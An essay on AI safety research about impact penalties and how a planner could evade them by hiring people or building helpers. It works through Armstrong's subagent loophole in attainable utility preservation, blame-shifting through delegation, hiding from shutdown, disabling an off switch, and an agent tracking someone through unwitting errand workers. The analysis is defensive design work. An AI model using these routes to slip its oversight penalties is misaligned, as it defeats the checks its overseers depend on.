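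### Influence in bits

The obvious measure compares what a person does under the plan with what they would do under the null action. Let p be the chance that someone does a particular thing if the planner carries out its plan, and r the chance that they do it if the planner does nothing. Then

influence = p × log₂(p/r) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the bit. It is 0 when the plan makes no difference and 1 when the plan turns a coin toss into a certainty. Using it to penalize recruitment is an illustration, not a published proposal.

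Suppose the courier has a 1% chance of driving to 12 Elm Street this morning without being hired, and a 95% chance if the planner hires her. Her score is 0.95 × log₂(95) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.99), or about 6.0 bits.

| What people do | Under the null action | Under the plan | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courier makes a trip | 1% | 95% | 6.0 bits |
| A barista makes a particular drink | 1% | 99% | 6.5 bits |
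| A million voters back a candidate | 50% each | 52% each | 1,154 bits together |

Ordering a coffee scores higher than sending the courier, because baristas are more reliable than traffic. Each voter adds only about a thousandth of a bit, but if the voters decide independently, the plan turns an even race into a near-certain win. The election's total is therefore rightly large, but 178 people ordering coffee would reach the same total.

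Influence therefore doesn't track danger. The courier scores 6.0 bits whether her parcel holds a birthday present or a stolen key. The measure also gives low scores to recruits who were already likely to do harm. If the planner raises someone's chance of burning down a warehouse from 60% to 95%, that person scores about 0.5 bits, a twelfth of the courier's score.

The closest published measure comes from research on teamwork. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI agents in two simple games about sharing a limited supply of apples. Some agents earned extra reward for changing what the others did, measured with the same kind of divergence, and their groups collected more apples. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, which let the others tell from its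 movements that there was an apple just out of their sight.

A penalty on the same quantity would have discouraged that agent from being helpful. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also gain influence in uncooperative ways, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that their reward counts an agent's effect on others whether or not anyone benefits.

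They also compare the other agent's behavior with its average behavior across everything the first agent might have done, weighted by how likely the first agent was to do it, rather than with its behavior after a null action. A planner that always hires the courier has only one action to average over, so its influence score would be zero. If it hired her half the time, the score would be about 0.8 bits. A penalty that used this average would be lowest for the planners that recruit most consistently, so the null action is the better baseline.

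### What a price per bit would do

In the contract example, hiring the twenty brokers was worth 90 points and working alone was worth 50. If each broker's behavior changes as much as the courier's, the changes total about 120 bits. At a penalty of 0.35 points per bit, the value of hiring falls to about 48 points. The creation penalty already lowers the value of building agents to 40, so the planner now does the work itself.

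This result does not hold when the planner can rent the other company's negotiator. Renting was worth 98 points, and it redirects only one agent. At 6.0 bits, the penalty is about 2 points, which leaves renting far ahead at 96. To bring it below 50, designers would need a penalty of about 8 points per bit, and getting a cup of coffee would then be penalized 52 points. The measure tracks how far the planner moves an agent but not what the agent can do, so recruiting one very capable agent incurs a much smaller penalty than recruiting twenty ordinary ones.

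Even the lower penalty rate would discourage some of the most valuable things a planner could do. Suppose it could warn 10,000 people that a river is about to flood, which would raise each person's chance of leaving home tonight from 2% to 97%. That is 5.3 bits per person, and the total penalty would be over 18,000 points. A planner that didn't put a very high value on those people's safety wouldn't warn them.

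The score also depends on how finely the designers describe behavior. If they record only that the courier "makes a delivery", she does that every morning, so the planner's influence is about zero. If they record the route and the time of arrival, the chance that she would have made that exact trip anyway might be one in a million, and her score rises to 18.6 bits. If they put the chance at zero, the score is infinite. The rented negotiator would likewise score much more than 6.0 bits if the designers counted every offer it made. The designers would need to fix a level of detail in advance and use it for every plan.

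### Counting only intended influence

The penalty could be narrowed to exclude accidental direction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. Steps toward a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch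 it off first.

By this definition, the planner intends the courier's trip, because it wouldn't pay her if she were going to make the trip anyway. It doesn't intend to delay the drivers stuck behind her van. Excluding those drivers is an improvement, since a plan carried out in a city slightly changes what thousands of people do. The voter example needs a refinement that Ward and colleagues add for agents with several reasons to act. Guaranteeing that one voter would change their mind wouldn't make the campaign unnecessary, but guaranteeing that enough voters would do so would, so the definition considers outcomes in groups.

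Known side effects are the first weakness. Suppose the courier skips her usual delivery of blood samples to a hospital to carry the planner's parcel. The planner foresees this but gains nothing from it, so the missed delivery is in the same position as Alice's car.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car, then runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. A planner that never works out how its broker will get the signature doesn't intend the bribe either, so the charge would give it a reason not to find out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a philosophical account that might close this loophole, in which a manipulator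 needs only the intent to achieve an aim and recklessness about how.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines intent for settings with several agents, but the definition assumes that all of them know the structure of the game. That assumption fails for a worker who wrongly thinks an envelope holds only a contract.

The test also covers too many cases. The planner intends both the barista to make the drink and the residents to leave their homes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation system that can keep a viewer watching by matching their taste or, equally well, by showing them something addictive. By the paper's definition, the system intends the viewer to watch in both cases, so intention can't separate good service from manipulation.

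### What people would refuse if they knew

A second option is to penalize only influence that a person would reject if they knew what the planner knew. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously weigh, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions. Carroll and colleagues say that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

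Coffee and flood warnings would then carry no penalty, but the broker with the hidden bribe would. The penalty would also cover a scheme that JURIST's commentary describes, in which an AI agent tries to learn a particular person's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to report which car is parked outside a house at night. Under plain influence, these three errands might score 18 bits, slightly less than three coffees. But the workers would probably refuse if they knew they were helping to track someone, so this test would penalize the errands and not the coffees.

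This measure misses recruits who agree with full knowledge. A hired arsonist who has heard the whole plan and likes the pay isn't a victim of manipulation, so directing him would carry no penalty. The answer may also depend on when someone asks the question. After the planner had influenced her for months, the warehouse manager would approve of everything she does for it. Designers would have to ask whether she would have approved before that influence began, but she might since have changed her mind for good reasons of her own.

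This is difficult to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has a rating scale for "action distortion potential", the potential for AI use to lead people to act in ways that don't express their authentic values. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the AI helps the user think through a decision and the user keeps full control of it. However, the scale rates only potential and doesn't establish what the user would have refused. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people directly also has problems, because people may misunderstand how a system works or tend to answer yes. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish between support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

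If designers let the planner estimate whether its recruits would agree to the work, it has a reason to predict that everyone would. Designers could instead require the planner to tell its recruits what the work is for. The recruits would then answer for themselves, and a reluctant broker could refuse.

### Continuing control

The third option is to penalize direction only while the planner can still steer the person. The averaging method that Jaques and colleagues used is useful here because we need to measure how closely someone's actions track changing instructions. Suppose the planner is equally likely to send the courier left or right at a junction, and she obeys 95% of the time. Each instruction then carries about 0.7 bits of influence, so twenty of them in a morning come to 14 bits. By contrast, a broker might receive a single instruction, to get a signature by Friday, and work out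 the rest herself.

This test excludes the barista and picks out the relationships most like the one between an agent and its subagent. But it also gives the planner a reason to give up control of its helpers, and a helper that nobody controls may be worse than one that takes orders.

| Person | Does the planner intend the influence? | Would they refuse if they knew? | Does control continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
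| Courier with a birthday present | Yes | No | Yes |
| Barista | Yes | No | No |
| Voters who believed false advertisements | Yes | Many would | No |
| Worker on one of the tracking errands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arsonist who knows the plan and has his money | Yes | No | No |

The three tests give the same results for the arsonist, the most dangerous person in the table, as for the barista, so no combination of them would add a penalty for him without adding one for her. To tell them apart, designers have to look at what each person goes on to do.

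### Employees and contractors

Courts have long had to decide when one person is responsible for another's actions. Under the legal definition of agency quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), one person must act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and both must agree to this. The definition includes no requirement about who created the agent.

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of employment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the test as control over the manner of the work, not only the result. A client who hires an independent contractor usually chooses only the result. For example, someone who asks a plumber to fix a leak doesn't tell her how to do the repair, and generally isn't liable if she carelessly floods the flat below.

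A courier who follows the planner's instructions at every junction resembles an employee. A broker who must get a signature by Friday is closer to a contractor. If designers copied the legal rule and exempted contractors, the planner could easily avoid the penalty. Suppose it loses 3 points for each employee it directs and nothing for contractors. Employing twenty brokers then brings a penalty of 60 points, which lowers the plan's score from 90 to 30 and makes working alone the better choice. But the planner could keep the same brokers, call them contractors, pay them by result, and let them choose their own methods. If the looser arrangement loses 5 points of value, the plan scores 85 with no penalty, although the same people do the same job for the same purpose.

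Companies face a similar incentive. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. France's top court reversed its earlier position on such drivers in July 2025, after Uber had changed its app, according to JURIST. These cases concerned drivers' rights rather than liability for their mistakes, but they depended on the same question of control. Uber may really have given its drivers more freedom. A planner could do the same for its recruits, but a recruit with more freedom isn't necessarily safer when the plan is harmful.

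The commentary draws on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen to argue that courts should judge an arrangement by who or what is actually in control, however the paperwork describes it. It adds that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. This approach would cover a planner that changed only the arrangement's label, but not one that gave its brokers a goal and a large bonus and then left them alone.

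An American court has considered a version of the argument in a case about AI. Job applicants sued Workday, a software company, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against them. Workday replied that employment discrimination law didn't cover software vendors. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that the court said accepting this would let companies escape liability for hiring decisions by saying they had delegated them to someone else, or to an AI.

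Some duties stay with the client no matter who does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority couldn't delegate its duty to the child. The authority had to make sure that whoever ran the lesson took proper care, so hiring a reputable contractor wasn't enough.

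Designers could give a planner duties like this, such as ensuring that nobody offers a bribe to win the contract, whether as an employee, a contractor or a volunteer. Nobody would then have to measure how much control the planner had over the broker. But designers would have to list the harms in advance, and the duties wouldn't cover any they forgot.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence the court has ordered. Designers could likewise presume that a planner directed a recruit unless the planner can produce all the messages it sent to the recruit.

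It may be hard to find out who is directing a recruited AI system. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but can't show who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acted. They propose a register that ties each AI system to an identified person or company. Such a register would help most with a direction charge if it also recorded who was giving the AI system its orders at the time, since an owner may rent the system out many times a day.

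### Innocent helpers and accomplices

Criminal law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper as if they had done the act themselves. In an old English case that Krook recounts, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. A court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was an innocent agent, like the hired workers who don't know what their errands are for.

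A helper who does know may be guilty too. To convict someone as an accessory, prosecutors must show that the person helped or encouraged the crime and intended to do so, knowing the essential facts. The helper's guilt doesn't reduce the organizer's. The organizer can face the same charge as the person who carries out the crime, and a court can convict the organizer even if it acquits that person.

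The amount of influence hardly matters in these cases. Krook cites a 1997 decision in which the English Court of Appeal said that a husband gives enough encouragement if he answers "oh goody" when told that someone intends to kill his wife. If that remark raised the chance of the murder from 98% to 99%, it would score less than a hundredth of a bit. The law of complicity therefore covers some of the recruitment that an influence measure penalizes least, such as recruiting the would-be arsonist who needed only a little encouragement.

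These rules assume that the organizer is a person. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the idea "very wise", and police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. Krook thinks a person who had encouraged Chail would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but a chatbot is not a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in the legal sense.

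The difficulty grows when an AI system does the hiring. In Krook's main example, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and run its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, the workers may not know about it, and nobody can prosecute the agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for a company founder who hands the business to a team of AI agents and stops supervising them.

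Krook works through five such cases with four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker. Of the 20 results, Krook finds clear liability in one, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is none. These counts make the gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any of the cases. A crime leaves nobody to hold liable only if the user meant no harm or can't be found, the workers didn't know what they were contributing to, and the developer took reasonable care.

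The gap may be wider than Krook allows when a user plans one crime and the AI agent commits a worse one of the same kind. Krook would hold the user responsible for the worse crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help with the worse crime.

Krook's remedies include strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, for users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge. One model is the UK's Animals Act, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for harm it does after escaping. Strict liability makes more sense for users than for workers, because someone paid $25 to photograph a building is the person least able to tell what the photograph is for. The threat of prosecution might make workers ask more questions, but it would affect the planner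 only by reducing the number of applicants or raising the pay they demand.

Designers of a penalty have an easier task than prosecutors. They are setting a score, not punishing anyone, so they don't need to prove that the planner has a guilty mind or is a legal person. They can count whatever an ignorant helper does as the planner's own act. They can do the same with a willing accomplice, without reducing the planner's penalty because the accomplice is also guilty, even though most people's instincts about blame are different.

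### Who gets the blame

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested whether people use delegates to avoid responsibility. In three laboratory experiments, participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when delegates made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that both the principal and the delegate feel less responsible, the principal because they didn't choose the amount and the delegate because they were only following orders.

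Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, then measured whom other people hold responsible. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair split gave 9 each to players A and B and 1 each to the other two. Player A could choose a split or hand the choice to B, who couldn't refuse. One of the two disadvantaged players, picked at random, could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

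| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The punishers took about 5 points in total for an unfair split whether A or B chose it, but delegating moved most of the punishment from A to B. Delegating also earned A more on average. B chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a player A who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.9 points, compared with 4.7 to 4.8 points for choosing either split directly.

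Players seem to have understood this, since 56% of A players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, while the punishers kept sparing A.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether a penalty makes planners recruit. A punishment that fell mainly on whoever made the final choice tripled the use of delegates. The evidence is limited, because the two percentages come from only 35 and 36 groups and the students played for a few dollars each. Some may also have delegated out of guilt, which wouldn't influence a planner. But the difference between 5.9 and 4.7 would be reason enough for a planner that compares expected scores to delegate.

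In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerized die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Punishers then took 2.98 points from A after an unfair result, less than when A chose it directly (4.64) but more than twice as much as when A delegated to B. In a third version, A could only choose the fair split or delegate, so an unfair result could happen only if A delegated. After an unfair result, A still lost only 1.53 points, while B lost 2.85.

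Designers who set a penalty for hiring by what feels fair would probably set it too low, because a planner that caused harm through a broker would look much less guilty than one that did the harm itself. This would be so even if the planner had picked the broker because she was likely to cause it.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that designers might adapt. They divide responsibility among the players in proportion to how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for measures based on the outcome and 29% for those based on the players' intentions. Unlike a count of bits, it depends on how much an action raises the probability of harm, so ordering a coffee adds nothing because it doesn't make harm more likely.

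As it stands, the measure would assign far too little responsibility to a planner. It assigned A only 2% when B made the unfair choice, because its baseline is how people usually play, including how often A players choose the unfair split themselves. If A and B are about equally likely to be unfair, handing the choice to B barely changes the probability of an unfair split. A planner that would otherwise have offered the bribe itself could hire a broker to do it and seem to have added almost nothing. The averaging method of Jaques and colleagues had the same flaw.

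Measuring from the null action gives a more sensible result. If the planner does nothing, nobody offers a bribe. Hiring a broker who has a 40% chance of offering one raises the probability from 0 to 40%, and her own decision raises it to 100%, so the planner's share is 40%. If it picks a broker who is 95% certain to offer the bribe, its share is 95%. The penalty would therefore be larger for choosing a reliable recruit than an unreliable one. But a planner could then hire a hundred unreliable brokers for the same job, with a smaller penalty for each, and be almost certain of a bribe. To prevent that, designers would have to calculate the probability for the whole plan, not for each broker separately.

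## Should the charge fall on power or effects, whoever acts?

Designers who calculate the probability of harm for a whole plan don't need to count agents or ask who created them. A bribe does the same damage whether it comes from the planner, a robot it built or a broker it hired. Some impact measures take this approach by penalizing changes in the world. Others penalize changes in the planner's power, meaning what it could do if it tried. A planner can get around these power penalties by using helpers.

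### What the planner could do

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, the best-known penalty on power. It is based on the idea that a change in someone's ability to achieve one goal usually changes their ability to achieve others. For example, someone who has gone hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. A planner that keeps its ability to achieve many test goals about the same will probably keep the designers' real goal achievable too, even if they specified it wrongly.

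For a situation s and a possible action a, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)|

Null means doing nothing for one step, and each i is a test goal. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the planner could expect on test goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting slightly less. Qᵢ(s, null) is the same total if it did nothing now and pursued the goal from the next step. The vertical bars make gains and losses both count as positive, and Σ adds them up over all the test goals. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by the planner's total ability to achieve the test goals, multiply by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

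The penalty counts gains in power as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would miss a planner that avoids shutdown. A planner that expects someone to switch it off could hide in the factory, which would leave it better able to achieve every test goal than if it had done nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds, where the planner had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the test goals at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had listed. The planner could not build or hire a helper in any of these worlds.

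### The red and blue buttons

Armstrong added a helper in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his grid world, the planner is a robot that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward is worth more the sooner it comes. The only test goal is a red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the planner could get a robot onto that button if it tried.

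The planner starts eight moves from the red button. If each move of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the planner's ability to achieve the test goal starts at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Armstrong first considers penalizing only increases above this level.

A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one. There, the planner could reach the red button in one move, so its ability would be 0.9 and it would incur a penalty for the extra 0.47. It can avoid the penalty by taking a winding corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button, but that route takes 28 moves and reduces the reward to 0.05.

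The planner can build a second robot from parts lying nearby and program it to take the short corridor, which takes nine moves. When this helper passes the red button, it is one move from it, but the planner is still eight moves away and cannot make the helper turn. The planner's own ability is still 0.43, so it incurs no penalty. The plan is worthwhile if building the helper takes fewer than 19 moves.

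This works only if the planner gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south!", the planner could get the red button pressed in one move, so its ability would rise to 0.9 and it would incur the penalty it was trying to avoid. The planner must also fix the helper's program early and make it hard to change, because a half-built helper that it could still send to the red button would also add to its power.

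The red button stands for something designers might worry about. In Armstrong's earlier *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), certain squares permanently give any robot that steps on them the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty keeps the planner from moving any closer to these squares, so it zigzags down a corridor to stay exactly two moves away. A helper can walk straight onto one and teleport to the blue button, while the planner stays where it is and incurs no penalty.

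Armstrong notes that the planner doesn't need a helper. If it can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can take the short corridor itself, because it can no longer turn toward the red button. A penalty on what the planner could do gives it a reason to restrict its future actions, and an uncontrolled helper is a convenient way to do that.

### Which baseline?

The result depends on what designers compare the planner's power with. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers who study side effects still usually compare a plan with a case in which the system does nothing. Doing nothing could mean that the system never acted, or only that it skips its latest action.

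Turner and colleagues chose the second option, the stepwise baseline, because the first can reward a planner for undoing its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, since the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. The stepwise baseline also accounts for other people's reactions to what the planner has done.

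In Armstrong's example, the planner avoids the penalty by programming a helper to wait for two turns and then do whatever serves the planner's goal. During those two turns the helper can't affect how quickly the planner could reach the red button, so switching the helper on incurs no penalty. From then on the planner does nothing, so its latest action is always the null action and the penalty is always zero, whatever the helper does.

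| What the penalty measures | Effect of building a helper |
|---|---|
| Changes in the planner's power, compared with skipping its latest action | The helper can do anything |
| Gains in the planner's power, compared with never acting | The helper can gain power but can't press the red button |
| Losses of the planner's power, compared with never acting | The penalty still works |
| Changes in the world, compared with never acting | The penalty still works |

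In the second row, the helper can't press the red button because the planner could then get it pressed just by waiting, which would raise the planner's measured power. The penalty on having the power to do something has turned into a weaker penalty on doing it. The last row describes measures like Armstrong and Levinstein's, which compare features of the world regardless of who changed them.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that neither baseline is always a safe course of action. For example, if a planner with employees were running a night shift at a warehouse, doing nothing could leave people unpaid or without instructions in an emergency, and a penalty for departing from that baseline would discourage the planner from helping.

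### Krakovna's reply

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replied that designers can still penalize a helper's effects. Her method predicts the world after the planner acts and then does nothing for several steps, and compares it with the world predicted if the planner does nothing throughout. If the planner's action switches on a helper, the first prediction includes what the helper does while the planner waits.

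Krakovna thinks the helper escapes the penalty only if it does nothing that affects the test goals, and that designers can choose test goals that make this difficult. They could add a goal of reaching any state other than the one the grid was in before the planner built the helper. The grid stays in that state if nobody builds a helper and leaves it as soon as a helper moves, so building one would incur a penalty.

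In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thought impossible. Krakovna answered that it requires only recognizing the starting state. She seems right about the grid world, where nothing else moves. But in a city, the state changes every second with or without a helper, so this test goal would hardly distinguish the two cases. Designers would need test goals about particular effects, and a helper could avoid those effects.

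Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. The penalty has to be higher for building a helper than for other useful plans, but a helper with fine control over its surroundings could keep the penalty lower than the planner could by doing the job itself. Still, Krakovna's approach limits what the helper does. Armstrong's analysis suggests that looking ahead in this way gives results like those in the second row of the table, which is better than no limit.

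### The power to hire

Turner and colleagues did not discuss hiring, but their treatment of an off switch suggests how their penalty would apply to it. Suppose a test goal gives the planner one point for every step it stays on. With the discount used in their experiments, a planner that disables the switch now can expect 250 points. One that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so it can expect 249. The penalty is the difference, only 1 point, even though the action decides whether anyone can switch the planner off. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the two choices at a later time, when the planner that did nothing has already lost its chance to disable the switch.

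A planner with money and internet access can usually hire a broker tomorrow if it doesn't hire one today. Suppose a test goal is worth 1 point when a supplier signs a contract, which happens ten steps after the planner hires a broker. With the same discount, hiring now is worth 0.961 and hiring at the next step is worth 0.957, a difference of about 0.004. Looking nine steps ahead raises the difference to only 0.035, because the planner could still hire someone then. The baseline already includes the power to hire, so using it adds little to the penalty.

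This is an inference from the formula, and it has an exception. Suppose the test goal is to open a particular door tonight, and the only guard with the key will take another job if the planner doesn't hire him now. A planner that hires him can expect nearly 1 point, while one that waits can expect none, so the penalty is almost 1. The penalty would therefore be small for a courier the planner could easily replace and large for a recruit who gives it something new. This improves on measuring how much each person's behavior changes, which scored ordering a coffee higher than hiring a courier.

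However, the guard adds to the planner's power only if the planner can decide what he does with the key. If the planner pays him in advance for one specific job and then cuts off all contact, he becomes like Armstrong's helper in the short corridor. The penalty would discourage a planner from keeping an obedient staff much more than from sending people off with fixed instructions. The legal distinction between employees and contractors had the same weakness.

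The penalty also treats building and hiring more alike than an agent-creation penalty does, though it doesn't always penalize both. If the planner could always have built the negotiator, the baseline already includes that power too.

### Carl and the vase

A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post thought the loophole existed because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The reader considered removing the comparison with the null action, so that the planner would incur a penalty whenever a test goal became easy to achieve. But then the planner would have a reason to stop any person nearby from becoming too good at that goal.

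The reader gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. Societies settle such questions with complicated rules, and the reader suspected that a robust impact measure would need some of this complexity. Turner disagreed, writing that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement" and that simple measures already work in complex environments.

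Turner may be right about a penalty on the planner's own power, which doesn't require anyone to assign blame. But a penalty on outcomes has to include or exclude what other people do. The maker of the delivery robot with a frozen program can reasonably answer for everything it breaks, somewhat as a parent can for a toddler. A hired broker is more like an adult son, whose parents can't reasonably answer for everything he does.

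### Paying for what others do

A penalty could apply to each burglary that happens under the plan but wouldn't have happened under the null action, whoever commits it. It would apply equally to burglaries by a person the planner hires and by a robot it builds. The planner couldn't lower the penalty by loosening its control over the burglar, because the penalty doesn't depend on control.

A penalty on effects, whoever causes them, would also cover people with no connection to the plan. Suppose the planner opens a shop that sells 10,000 ladders, and three customers use theirs to break into houses. If they would have bought ladders elsewhere, the comparison with the null action removes their burglaries from the total. But if the shop's low prices led to three extra burglaries, the planner incurs three times the penalty for hiring one burglar. It might then refuse to sell ladders or start following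 its customers.

Designers could reduce this problem by giving less weight to harm that passes through other people's decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows how to separate that part of an action's effect from the rest. In the paper's main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. Changing the AI's recommendation might help the patient because the new treatment is better, or because the change prompts the clinician to override it.

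To separate the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine that the AI makes its original recommendation but the clinician acts as if the AI had made the new one. Any change in the patient's outcome must then come through the clinician. In their simulations, a large part of an action's effect often came through other agents. They also note that estimating the size of this part from data generally requires further assumptions.

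The same method could apply to a planner that unlocks a warehouse gate and sends a message to an arsonist. Suppose the chance of a fire is 1% if the planner does nothing and 41% if it does both. If the gate stayed locked but the arsonist acted as he would under the plan, the chance would be 31%. So 30 of the extra 40 percentage points come through his actions, and the other 10 come from the open gate.

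If designers ignored what passes through other people, the planner would be penalized for only 10 points and would have a reason to make the arsonist do more of the work. If they counted all of it, the planner would be penalized for 40 points but would have a reason to restrict what people can do. A weight of one half gives 25 points and a milder version of both problems.

One argument for full weight comes from *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023). In its example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that if Omar learns this, there is an 80% chance he will kill Mouzone. Stringer tells Omar, who freely decides to take revenge. In another version, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him.

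In Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free choice breaks the causal link between what Stringer said and the death. Blomberg thinks the law may have good reasons for this rule but that the rule doesn't hold in morality. Stringer intended the death, foresaw how it would happen and caused it in both cases, so he is fully to blame in both. Omar is also fully to blame, but that doesn't reduce Stringer's blame. Other philosophers hold a person responsible for someone else's free act only if that person authorized or directed it, and Stringer did neither.

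Blomberg's view is the better guide for a penalty, because a planner could easily recruit people the way Stringer recruited Omar. It could find someone with a grudge, tell them something true, and let them act on it. The argument depends on intention, though, so it doesn't require full weight for the ladder shop. Blomberg suggests that people who carelessly bring about someone else's wrongdoing are also to blame, but less so. Designers could give full weight to harm the planner aims at through others and partial weight to harm it only foresees, if they could tell the two apart.

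### Giving people power

A planner can serve its plan by giving people money, tools or knowledge. A penalty on outcomes would apply only if those people did harm, and a penalty on the planner's power might even fall, since giving away money would leave the planner with less. But some researchers want AI systems to give people more power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose making this an AI system's whole objective.

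They measure a person's power by how many goals that person could achieve. For each possible goal, the system estimates the chance that the person would achieve it if they wanted to, squares that chance, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm:

power = log₂ (Σ chance²)

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and a person who can choose among four has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options, so a person choosing between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

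The system doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. In a small test, a robot shared a grid with a person behind a locked door and had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

Adding up everyone's bits would let a system give a great deal of power to a few people, so Heitzig and Potham use a different total. In their basic version, each person counts as 1 divided by the sum of their squared chances, and the system tries to keep the total of these fractions low. A person with two certain options counts as 1/2, and one with a single option counts as 1. Taking away someone's last real choice therefore adds 1/2 to the total. Giving unlimited power to another person with two options could not offset this, because it would remove less than 1/2.

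Suppose a planner could give petrol to a man who might burn down a neighbor's warehouse. The man and the neighbor each have eight options. The petrol would give the man ten, and a fire would leave the neighbor with two. If the planner added up bits, it would hand over the petrol whenever the chance of a fire was below about 16%. If it used the fractions instead, the limit would be about 7%. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham expect their system to be more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, but a system like that can still accept a 5% chance of arson.

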